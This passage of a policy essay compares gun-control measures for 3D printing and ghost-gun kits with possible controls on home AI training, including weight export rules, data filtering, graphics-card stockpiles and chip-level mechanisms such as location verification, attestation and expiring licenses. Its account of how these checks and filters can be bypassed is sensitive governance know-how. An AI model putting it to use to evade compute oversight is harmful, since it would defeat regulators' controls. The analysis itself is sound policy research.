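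A filter could easily do little to stop determined gunmakers and also be a nuisance to everyone else, and the base rates make this likely unless the software is extremely accurate. The opponents' practical objections still conflict to some extent, because a filter too weak to stop anyone can't give the state control over what people make.

### Copiers that refuse banknotes

A machine can reliably recognize a forbidden job under the right conditions, as some color copiers do with banknotes. Many banknotes include a small pattern of rings designed for machines to find, and a copier with detection software refuses to copy a note when it finds the pattern. A group of central banks also supplies detection software to companies that make image-editing programs, and Adobe has included it in Photoshop since the early 2000s.

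Copiers face the same base-rate problem as printers, since hardly anyone who uses one is copying money. They still rarely refuse harmless pages, because ordinary documents almost never contain the pattern by accident. If a copier wrongly refused one harmless page in 100 million (an invented rate, like those in the table), it would probably refuse none in 10 million. The check is also simple enough to run on the copier itself rather than on a remote server.

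Central banks also have the advantage of controlling what the copier must recognize. They design the banknotes, make all notes of one design nearly identical, and can put the same pattern on each new design. A forger also has to imitate the real note closely, because a forgery that doesn't look like money is worthless. Gun designs, by contrast, come from many people, most of whom don't want to help a filter, and a printed part has to work but doesn't have to look like any particular original.

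Few people have a good reason to make a full-size color copy of a banknote, so a copier that refuses rarely does any harm. Copier manufacturers are also easier to deal with because a few large companies, such as Canon, Ricoh and Xerox, make most office copiers. The industry has adopted banknote detection largely without laws requiring it. Many more companies make 3D printers. Decker estimates that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million.

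### Whether a training run is more like a banknote or a gun part

The market for AI chips has few designers, so it looks more like the market for copiers. A training run is more like a gun part, but in one respect it is harder to recognize. A gun file describes the finished object, so an expert with enough time could often work out what the object would do, whereas the files for a training run describe a process that must finish before the model exists. A library of known dangerous models would also be of limited use, because two runs with different data and code can produce similar abilities. Dangerous runs would be rare, which would cause the same problem with false alarms as it does for printers.

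Some training data could carry a mark like the one on banknotes. Researchers who write test questions for AI models sometimes add a unique string of characters, called a canary string, so that developers can find the questions and leave them out of training. The owners of a dangerous biological dataset could do the same, and training software could reject any file that contained the string. This would work if the owners chose to mark their data and every copy kept the string. It would not help with a general model that learned biology from unmarked textbooks and journal articles.

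## Restricting files, model weights, methods and data

Information controls restrict who may publish, share or possess a dangerous file, whereas a check built into a machine only stops that machine from using it. Someone who posts a gun design online may have supplied everyone who owns a 3D printer, while a shop that sells a printer to the wrong person has supplied only one printer. Protecting a secret takes little work while few people know it, because nobody has to inspect millions of home computers. Once copies circulate, a government has to find and delete each one.

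American authorities have been trying to restrict digital files for making guns since 2013, and their main opponent has been Defense Distributed, a Texas organization that promotes home gunmaking.

### The Defense Distributed dispute

In 2013, Defense Distributed published design files for several guns, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The State Department promptly told the group to take the files down, and later decided that some of them broke the rules on arms exports. Press reports said people had downloaded the Liberator files about 100,000 times in two days, and others reposted them on file-sharing sites. Defense Distributed removed its copies and sued the government in Texas.

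In April 2018, the government was still arguing in that case that 3D-printed guns posed unique threats to world peace and national security. Later that month it agreed to settle, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). Under the settlement, the State Department would temporarily change its list of controlled weapons so the files could go online immediately, and send a letter authorizing their publication.

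Eight states and the District of Columbia then sued in Washington State, where a federal court struck down both measures in 2019. The State Department had not given congressional committees the required 30 days' notice. It had also considered only whether restricting the files gave the United States a military or intelligence advantage, although Congress had told it to consider world peace, national security and foreign policy. And it had not explained why it no longer thought the files were dangerous.

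In January 2020, the government tried again through ordinary rulemaking, transferring control of most small firearms and their files from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the same day, arguing that the move "would effectively deregulate" the files, according to Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*. A judge blocked the transfer of the files that March, but an appeals court reversed the order 2–1 in April 2021. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (Nelson and Whaley, 2021), Judge Nelson held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Judge Whaley disagreed and objected that the new system would escape proper oversight.

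The Commerce Department kept some control over the files. Export rules generally don't cover published information, but after many public comments the department made an exception for gun files. Since May 26, 2021, people have needed a license to post certain files online, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021). The requirement covers files that software can turn, with little or no further work, into instructions for making a complete gun or its frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun. Designs that need more preparation can be posted without a license.

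In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general separately threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing the files for use by the state's residents. The company took them off its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people in the state.

Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020, but it screens out people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms license. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request for a Supreme Court hearing, it says that people have downloaded its materials millions of times. The dispute has therefore made the files somewhat harder to get from one publisher in one state, but has not affected the copies people already had.

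### Whether a gun file is speech or a tool

The argument that code is speech comes from disputes in the 1990s, when two professors wanted to publish encryption programs online without an export license. Appeals courts held that their source code, the human-readable form of a program, was speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The other ruling, *Bernstein*, lost its legal force when the court agreed to rehear the case.

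A file can still be unlawful to share even if a court treats it as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a law against distributing it, because the law targeted what the program did.

In February 2026, a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, went further. Krause (2026) wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code at all. Judge Krause rejected the comparison with music because a score has no purely practical use, while code can make a machine do something. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, Krause added that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. Krause also compared code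 to navigation charts, which courts have treated more like compasses than books.

Under the new test, a court must consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it expresses, if anything. The Third Circuit did not apply this test to the gun files. In its complaint, Defense Distributed had called them important technical, artistic and political expression, but had not explained what the different kinds of file did or which of them New Jersey had banned. The company lost because it declined a chance to add those details.

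Commentators disagree about what the decision means. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* says it confirms that states may restrict the files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says it improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code if they can show it is expressive. Everytown Law overstates the result, since a publisher who described its files properly might still win.

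Defense Distributed calls its files "mere information stores" that don't run by themselves. To make a gun, a person also needs other software, a printer, materials and some judgment. The company wants courts to treat code that communicates something as speech, and to consider its function only when deciding whether a restriction is justified. The state would then have to justify its law from the start, whereas under the Third Circuit's test the publisher must first show that the code is expressive.

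The U.S. Supreme Court has not said whether it will take the case. New Jersey first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response in September and the state filed one on November 25, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The petitioners also ask whether New Jersey's federal court should have sent the case back to Texas, so the justices could take the case without deciding the question about code.

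### State laws on gun files

A 2018 New Jersey law covers digital models that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. Distributing one to an unlicensed person in the state is a second-degree crime, which usually carries five to ten years in prison. In 2026, the state also banned unlicensed people from possessing these files, according to States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*.

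California has relied mostly on lawsuits. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (2023) lets state and local government lawyers seek up to $25,000 per violation from anyone who knowingly distributes gun code to people in California. Exempt recipients include federally licensed gun manufacturers and police forces. The distributor is also strictly liable for any injury or damage that someone causes with a gun made from the code, so the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

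A second California law, AB 1263, took effect in January 2026. It lets injured people themselves sue over the distribution of gun code and covers files for barrels, silencers, large magazines and other accessories, according to the California Department of Justice's *New Laws Related to Ghost Guns, Firearm Manufacturing* (2025). If a website offers gun code to unlicensed Californians and encourages visitors to share it or make guns with it, a court will presume that its operators have broken the law unless they show otherwise.

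New York's 2026 budget, which also requires filters in 3D printers, makes it a felony to distribute or sell gun-printing code without both a gunsmith license and a federal firearms license. Barros Farrar warns in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the ban could affect journalists and researchers who study homemade guns. Washington State's 2026 law also targets gun-printing files, while new laws in Maine and Virginia deal mainly with guns that lack serial numbers.

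These laws work best against publishers whose name and address are known and who have money to lose. New Jersey's threat of prosecution made Defense Distributed block unlicensed residents, but it would have less effect on someone who posts files anonymously from abroad. A ban on possession is hard to enforce because police rarely know what is on a person's computer, so it mostly gives prosecutors an additional charge against someone they are already investigating.

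### Model weights

Developers use methods, code and data to train a model, and training produces the model's weights. The weights are the closest of the four to a print-ready gun file, because a person can use them without understanding them. They are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so the case for treating them as speech under the Third Circuit's test is probably weak, although a developer could argue that publishing them lets scientists study the model. A paper describing a training method is ordinary speech, and source code falls between the paper and the weights.

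In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the first American export controls on model weights, in what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have needed a license to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for close allies. The rule exempted open-weight models, so a company that couldn't get a license to give its weights to one foreign customer could have lawfully published them for anyone to download. The Commerce Department had closed this gap for gun files but chose to leave it open for AI, partly because open models have large benefits for research and business.

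On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It objected to the burden on American companies and to the way the rule ranked friendly countries. That July, in its AI Action Plan, the administration encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

Even if the rule had survived, it would have had little effect on home training. Someone who trains a model in Ohio and uses it there exports nothing. Controls on weights mainly limit how far a trained model spreads, and they have to work before the first public release. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing and modifying them.

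The size of model files does little to stop people from copying them. The largest compressed model that fits on a top gaming graphics card is about 20 gigabytes, which takes under half an hour to download on a 100-megabit connection. Even a compressed copy of the far larger Kimi K3 would take only about a day and a half.

Governments could still borrow from the gun laws. Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, such as Hugging Face, and a law like AB 1263 would give those sites a strong reason to remove a model once someone had shown it to be dangerous. That would stop casual users, who probably make up most of those who would misuse it. Strict liability would make a wealthy company test a model carefully before releasing it, but a hobbyist who could never pay the damages would have less reason to. The victim of a cyberattack would also have to prove which model the attacker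 had used.

### Methods and training code

A developer who withholds a model's weights but publishes the method gives others a chance to reproduce the model. OpenAI did this in February 2019, when it described GPT-2 in a paper but withheld the largest version because of concerns about misuse. That August, before OpenAI released that version, two recent computer science graduates announced that they had trained a similar model using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. With cheap desktop hardware, outsiders could reproduce a model sooner because they would not have to raise the money.

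Biologists have argued about publishing dangerous methods for longer than AI researchers have. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two research teams to leave important details out of papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. Critics said other scientists needed those details to watch for similar changes in nature. In March 2012, the board reversed its advice, unanimously for one paper and by a majority for the other, and journals published both later that year. The board could only make recommendations, but the teams waited for months while governments and scientists debated the risks.

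AI companies keep their methods secret mainly for commercial reasons, and this slows imitators, but often not for long. OpenAI introduced o1, an early reasoning model, in September 2024 without revealing how it had trained the model or showing users its full reasoning. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its weights and a paper explaining how DeepSeek had trained it. Methods also spread when employees change jobs, and California, where many of the companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

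A company also decides what to keep secret, and the methods that give it a commercial advantage may not be the ones that make dangerous models cheaper. Developers could be more selective by agreeing to withhold a particularly dangerous method. The agreement would work only while every group that knew the method took part, and it would have to allow some outside review, because secrecy also hides safety problems. A government that made such an agreement compulsory would be restricting scientific papers, where free speech protection is strongest.

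Restricting training code looks even less promising. The most widely used training software, PyTorch, is free, and researchers use it for medical imaging, weather forecasting and spam filters as well as language models. Karpathy's nanochat, the project behind the $73 version of GPT-2, is a complete system of roughly 8,000 lines of code for training a small chatbot. Thousands of people already have copies of these programs, and a competent programmer could write a replacement from published papers.

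Some of the training code that companies keep secret coordinates thousands of chips and handles failures among them. A person with one very powerful machine would need much less of the secret code, so cheaper hardware would remove some of the protection that difficult engineering provides today.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Data may be easier to control than methods, because a developer can remove the material that teaches a dangerous skill and still publish everything else. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about such threats than the others and did about as well on unrelated tests. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for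 training.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. But by the usual rule of thumb, the longest attempt took only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which an H100 can perform in about nine hours. Running the chip for 90 days would provide about 250 times as much computing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that filtering would withstand cheap home training. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

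Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured the effect of filtering in units of compute. They removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. If the same were true of a dangerous skill, people who had only filtered data would have to wait longer before they could afford to train it at home. With compute efficiency improving by a factor of g each year, the extra wait would be

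ln(7,000) / ln(g) years,

or about six years at 4.5-fold a year and a little over three at 15-fold. The delay would disappear for anyone who could put the missing data back.

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory, released Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, in 2025. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data, and the model performed poorly on those viruses. Later that year, other researchers reported that fine-tuning had restored some of the missing abilities. Viral genomes are easy to find in public databases, so the exclusion protected mainly against people who used the model without fine-tuning it.

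### Whether data becomes the scarce input

If anyone can afford the computing, the people who hold the right data could become the new chokepoint. General text will not provide one, because so much of it is freely available. A common rule from DeepMind's research on efficient training is to use about 20 tokens per weight. Training with C operations then calls for about √(C/120) weights. For 10²⁶ operations, that is roughly 900 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens. FineWeb, a free collection of web text, contains about 15 trillion tokens and fits on a few large hard drives.

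Laboratory measurements are a better candidate for restriction. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over half a century and put in a public database. Training took little computing, so the data was much harder to produce than the model. A model that predicts how changes to a virus affect its behavior would need similar measurements of viruses, and only a limited number of laboratories have the equipment and permits to make the most dangerous measurements.

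Biosecurity researchers proposed controls on such data in *Science* in early 2026. Their "biosecurity data levels" resemble the safety levels that laboratories use for handling germs. The great majority of biological data would stay open, but researchers who wanted the most sensitive data would have to prove their identity and work under closer supervision. Scientists already use similar systems. GISAID, a database of flu and coronavirus genomes, requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms, and the National Institutes of Health reviews requests for some human genetic data. Governments pay for much of this research, so they could impose the controls as a condition of funding, without a general ban on publishing data.

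Many scientists would object to losing open access. Chinese researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. A slow approval process could lead to more deaths in the next outbreak, especially in countries whose scientists lack well-known institutions to vouch for them. The proposal reduces this problem by restricting little data, but someone would still have to decide quickly which new data belonged in the strictest level.

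Public data is as hard to recall as the files for the Liberator, a 3D-printed gun. Copies of textbooks, journal articles and thousands of viral genomes are on computers around the world, so tiered access can mainly protect unpublished measurements. How much that helps depends on how capable a model can become from existing data alone, which is uncertain.

Models can also produce training data. Someone with access to an unfiltered model could use it to write about the subjects that a filter had removed, so developers who control dangerous data would also have to control their models' output on those subjects. A language model can't replace laboratory measurements, because its prediction about an untested virus may be wrong and only an experiment would reveal the mistake. In programming, however, a model can produce new training examples by attempting a task, running the code and learning from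 whether it worked. Restrictions on data would therefore do much less to prevent cyberattacks than to prevent the misuse of biology.

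## Kits, parts and machines already sold

A rule on how companies build or sell a machine does not affect the installed base, meaning the machines already sold and in use when the rule takes effect. Guns, 3D printers and computers last for years, so at first the rule will cover almost none of those in use. The United States has several years of figures on one such rule, which covers kits for making guns at home.

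### The federal rule on gun kits

American law treats the frame or receiver as the gun, so companies could sell kits in which that part was not quite finished without running background checks on buyers. Buyers who finished the work at home had a working gun with no serial number. Officials call these weapons privately made firearms, but most people call them ghost guns.

In August 2022, a rule from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) classified many of the kits as firearms. Sellers now have to add serial numbers, run background checks and verify that buyers are at least 21, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks*.

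Gun groups sued, arguing that the Gun Control Act of 1968 did not cover such kits. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on March 26, 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for seven of the nine justices, concluded that the act covers at least some kits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Gorsuch pointed out that people call an IKEA table a table even when it still needs hours of assembly. The decision leaves room for lawsuits over particular products, as Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on "ghost guns"*, so a kit that needs much more work might still fall outside the rule.

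The rule works through companies that sell kits, and someone who prints a frame at home doesn't need a kit. Police believe the ghost gun used to kill UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024 came from a 3D printer. The rule also did little about guns that people had already made. A homemade gun has to get a serial number when a licensed dealer takes it into stock, but most owners never need to take theirs to a dealer.

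### What the crime-gun figures show

Kit companies did not report their sales, so the California Department of Justice's *California's Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* treats guns recovered from suspected crimes as the most reliable measure of the problem. According to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, the number of privately made guns that police nationwide recovered and submitted for tracing rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023. It hardly grew in 2023, the first full year of the kit rule.

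The totals include conversion devices, which are small parts that make a semiautomatic gun fire like a machine gun. The law counts each device as a machine gun in its own right. Subtracting them changes the trend:

| Year | All privately made guns | Conversion devices | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
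| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The remainder fell by 11 percent in 2023, which looks more favorable to the kit rule than the flat total does. This figure is approximate, because another ATF table, which sorts the guns by type, lists fewer conversion devices for the same years.

None of these figures separates kit guns from printed ones. ATF improved its tracing system in August 2024 so that police could report printed guns more easily, but that was too late to affect the totals above. If some people switched from kits to printers after the rule took effect, the figures would not show it.

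Reporting also changed, and ATF attributes part of the long rise to police learning to recognize homemade guns and submit them for tracing. Outside California, police submitted an average of 3,421 a year from 2017 to 2021 and 16,799 a year in 2022 and 2023. Better reporting probably explains some of that fivefold jump, and it could also have masked a fall in the true number. ATF warns in *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* that traced guns are not a random sample, because police forces differ in which guns they trace.

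California reports that police recovered 17 percent fewer ghost guns in 2025 than in 2024, and 37 percent fewer than in 2021. Those figures imply a fall of about 24 percent between 2021 and 2024. Over the same three years, the state's gun homicide rate fell 35 percent, according to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California's Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (2026). Police may therefore have found fewer ghost guns partly because they had fewer shootings to investigate, although most recoveries come from cases of illegal possession.

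Too many policies changed at once to isolate the effect of the federal rule. Major parts of California's ghost-gun reforms took effect in June 2022, two months before the federal rule, according to Piedmont Exedra. The state also put $227 million over three budget years into programs to prevent retaliatory shootings. In San Diego County, where officials had banned ghost guns and sued the companies behind them, recoveries fell 39 percent in 2024, according to the Times of San Diego (2025). Restrictions on kits probably contributed to these declines, since they made kits harder to buy and the declines came afterward. A better test would compare the share of crime guns without serial numbers in states with and without such laws.

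The lag between sale and crime also makes the rule hard to judge. The Justice Department reports that for guns traced in 2023, the median time between the last known sale and recovery was 2.9 years. If ghost guns follow the same pattern and kit sales had been steady, ending all sales on the day the rule took effect would not have halved recoveries until the summer of 2025. Most ghost guns recovered in 2023 would still have come from kits sold before the rule, so that year's recoveries would have been a poor measure of whether it worked.

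Even a large fall would not prove that fewer criminals had guns. Privately made guns were only about 2 percent of the 1.9 million crime guns that police submitted for tracing from 2017 to 2021, so someone who can't buy a kit may get an ordinary gun instead.

### Printers and synthesizers already in use

The federal policy on DNA synthesizers covers only new machines, so a laboratory that bought one in 2024 can keep using it. According to 王, the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines.

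California's printer law also exempts existing machines. Lieb reports that the number of printers worldwide rose to more than 3 million in 2026, which works out at growth of about 39 percent a year since 2012. If that growth continued, the world would have about 8 million printers by May 2029, when New York's ban on selling printers without filters could begin, and about 16 million by mid-2031, when California's might. Almost none of the printers in use at either date would have a filter.

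If growth continued at the same rapid rate and every new printer sold anywhere had a filter, printers with filters would outnumber the older ones in about two years. But the older ones would still work, and people could look for them secondhand.

### How long old graphics cards would remain in use

A law requiring every new graphics card to include some control on AI training would not cover the cards already sold. Manufacturers shipped about 35 million desktop graphics cards in 2024, according to the market research firm Jon Peddie Research. Nobody publishes a reliable average for how long people use them, but many stay in use for years. Nvidia's GTX 1060 came out in 2016 and was still the most common card among users of the game store Steam until late 2022.

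If people buy s cards a year and each lasts an average of L years, about sL cards are in use. With s at 35 million and L at six years, that is 210 million cards. If every card lasted exactly L years, the share of cards in use without controls t years after the law took effect would be 1 − t/L. If every card had the same chance of leaving use each year, whatever its age, the share would be e^(−t/L). The real share would fall somewhere between, because few cards fail early and some last much longer than average.

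| Years after the law takes effect | Every card lasts six years | Random retirement, six-year average | Random retirement, ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 85% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 61% | 74% |
| 6 | 0% | 37% | 55% |
| 10 | 0% | 19% | 37% |

If cards stay in use for six years on average, those without controls would make up more than a quarter of the cards in use for four and a half to eight years after a requirement took effect. Lawmakers also have to allow time to write standards. If a law passed at the end of 2026 gave manufacturers the three years that New York's printer law allows, the share would not fall below a quarter until between mid-2034 and early 2038. It could take longer if people rushed to buy cards before the deadline or kept old ones because they disliked the new ones.

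For guns, the share left matters because each gun can do only limited harm. But someone training a model to publish needs just one suitable machine, so for cards the number left matters more. In the third column, the 19 percent left after ten years would be about 40 million cards. Most wouldn't be among the fastest, but if even one in fifty were, that would be 800,000 cards.

Unlike an old gun, an old card also becomes more useful as training algorithms improve. A top gaming card running at 40 percent of its rated speed for 90 days performs about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. DeepSeek's 2025 model V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴, so matching it on that card would require algorithms some 12,000 times as efficient. That would take nearly nine years if efficiency tripled each year and about four if it grew tenfold each year. If cards are retired at random after an average of six years, about a quarter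 of today's cards would still be in use in the slower case and half in the faster one. Many would have too little memory for the job, however good the algorithms were.

Used data center chips could be a greater concern. Nvidia has sold millions of chips from the H100's generation, each with more memory than a top gaming card and roughly ten times its speed. As companies replace them, some will reach the secondhand market at prices a hobbyist can afford, though many need special power and cooling. A law on new gaming cards would not affect those sales.

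### Trade-ins and buy-backs

A government could shorten the wait by paying people to give up old machines. Experience with guns suggests that voluntary offers bring in only a small share of what people own. San Diego County's gun safety events collected about 2,600 guns between 2021 and early 2025. Californians lawfully acquire 800,000 to 900,000 guns a year. If the county's share of those guns matches its share of the state's population, the events collected less than 1 percent as many guns as its residents acquired over the same period.

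People who plan to misuse a machine are the least likely to hand it in. A gamer might trade an old card for a discount on a faster one, but someone who valued the old card because it had no controls would keep it. In 1996 and 1997, Australia banned certain guns and made owners sell them to the government rather than relying on volunteers. It collected about 650,000, but owners who had never registered their guns could still hide them.

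Buying back 210 million graphics cards at an average of $300 each would cost $63 billion. If 95 percent of owners took part, about 10 million cards would remain. Buying back only the fastest cards would cost $8.4 billion if they made up one card in fifty and cost $2,000 each. But the program would have to keep expanding as better algorithms made it possible to train dangerous capabilities on slower cards.

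Trade-ins make more sense for DNA synthesizers. There are far fewer of them, manufacturers often know where they are, and most owners are laboratories that want to stay on good terms with their funders and suppliers. A federal requirement to replace or upgrade old machines would therefore be realistic, and the new policy could have included one for federally funded laboratories.

### Consumables and key parts

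A rule on the supplies a machine uses up can reach old machines as well as new ones. California has required background checks on ammunition buyers since 2019. A ghost gun from 2015 has no serial number or sales record, but its owner still needs ammunition. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention credits the checks with stopping some dangerous buyers and alerting police to people who have guns illegally. Owners can get around such a rule by stockpiling or buying elsewhere, and courts may strike it down. A federal appeals panel held the ammunition checks unconstitutional in July 2025, and the full court later agreed to rehear the case.

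Reagents, the chemicals that DNA synthesizers use, could serve the same purpose. DNA Script licenses buyers of its Syntax machines to use them with the company's own chemical kits. It has commercial reasons for this, but the arrangement would also let it refuse to supply owners of old machines until they added screening. The Institute for Progress' *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* recommends standard procedures for screening both machines and reagents. It also says that cryptography could allow screening on machines with no network connection, which would remove one reason to exempt old machines from screening.

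3D-printing plastic is a much less useful point of control. Printers of many brands accept the same material, and a gun takes only part of an inexpensive spool. Checking who buys the plastic would reveal as little as checking who buys gaming cards.

Another option is to control a part that people can't easily make. California's SB 704, which covers gun barrels, is one of two ghost-gun laws that took effect in January 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Releases Informational Bulletin on New Ghost Gun Laws* (2025). From July 2027, most buyers will have to get barrels from a licensed dealer and pass a check. This could stop someone who has printed a frame but still needs a barrel, but it won't affect a finished gun unless the barrel wears out.

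Graphics cards contain parts that are far harder to make than a gun barrel. Nobody can produce an advanced processor at home, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory that goes with it. Controls on those parts would affect anyone trying to build new cards outside the rules or improve old ones. Workshops in China already sell older Nvidia gaming cards rebuilt with twice their original memory, which makes them much better for AI. A law on graphics cards would also have to define, as the kit rule does for guns, when a collection of parts counts as a card. If it covered only complete cards, it would encourage companies to sell nearly complete ones. Controls on parts may not affect cards that already work, since those may never need another processor or memory chip.

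Electricity is the only thing AI training uses up in large amounts, so training has no good equivalent of ammunition or reagents. Nvidia's fastest gaming card of 2025 draws up to 575 watts, so running it continuously for 90 days would use about 1,240 kilowatt-hours. That is about half of what an average American home uses in the same period, and the increase would show on the meter. But an electric car uses about as much to travel 4,000 miles, so a power company would have no reason to suspect the customer of training a model.

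A person can train on the same files any number of times, so data is not a consumable. Access to a stronger model is more like a consumable for people training a smaller model on its answers, because they may need millions of answers and the company that runs the stronger model can cut off a suspicious customer. But anyone who has already saved enough answers can reuse them or pass them on, and someone training only on ordinary text doesn't need them.

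## Controls built into AI chips

A graphics card keeps working without its maker's help, so any lasting control over its use has to be built in from the start. A hardware-level control is a rule that the device enforces through its circuits or firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs a chip), without relying on a seller or an inspector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 ways of governing AI computing by how ready they are. Governments could already use most of those that rely on company records, export law or inspectors, but those in which a chip itself measures or stops a computation still need years of research.

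### How the mechanisms would work

Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the round trip was at most 600 kilometers, so the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Location verification could help a government find smuggled chips, but it doesn't show what they are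 computing.

A chip can prove something about its own state by issuing a signed report, a process called attestation. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware is validly signed, and it can then issue a signed report for another processor to verify. In principle, such reports could also show that a training run stayed under a compute limit, left out a forbidden dataset or passed a particular safety test.

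Proof-of-learning is one way to back up such a report. The developer saves copies of the model's weights during training and records which data was used between one copy and the next. An inspector then repeats a few stretches of the run and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. Repeating 1 percent of the run would take about 1 percent of its computing.

A usage meter counts operations. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for controlling uncooperative owners. For a stronger control, the researcher James Petrie proposes scattering about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

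The same blocks could enforce a license that expires. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. To refill it, the chip would generate a new random number, and a licensing authority would sign the number with its private key. The block would check the signature against a public key in its permanent memory. If the allowance ran out, the block would disrupt the circuits it guards, and the chip would stop working properly. In a gentler version from the research organization RAND, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1 percent of its normal speed, so a 90-day training run would take about 25 years.

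Limits on linking chips are meant to stop people from assembling large clusters. A chip could exchange data quickly with an approved group of chips but only slowly with any others. Nvidia used a cruder limit to satisfy the export rules of October 2022, selling versions of its data center chips for China with slower connections. In October 2023, the United States stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to restrict. Despite the slower connections, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these chips in 2024. Ansari adds that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents at ordinary internet speeds.

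Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine most of these functions. A second processor would sit with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and check all data going in or out. It could count operations, record which data the chip used and refuse jobs that broke a rule. Regulators could change the rules after the chip was sold, which is why the design is called flexible. If someone broke into the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

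Few of these controls exist in any product:

| Mechanism | In products | Prototypes and research results | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Nvidia's tracking software for data center GPUs | Not needed for the software version | Chips that stop working outside an approved region |
| Signed reports | Reports on a chip's identity and firmware | Proof-of-learning on small models | Proof of what happened in a whole frontier-scale run |
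| Usage metering | Counters for finding faults | No working governance version | Tamper-resistant counters with a maximum |
| Expiring licenses | Intel server processors with features that buyers pay to unlock | Circuit designs on paper | AI chips that need a license to keep running |
| Linking limits | Chips with slower connections | Nothing beyond those chips | Fast connections only within an approved group |
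| FlexHEG | Some components, such as secure processors | No complete system | The full enclosure with changeable rules |

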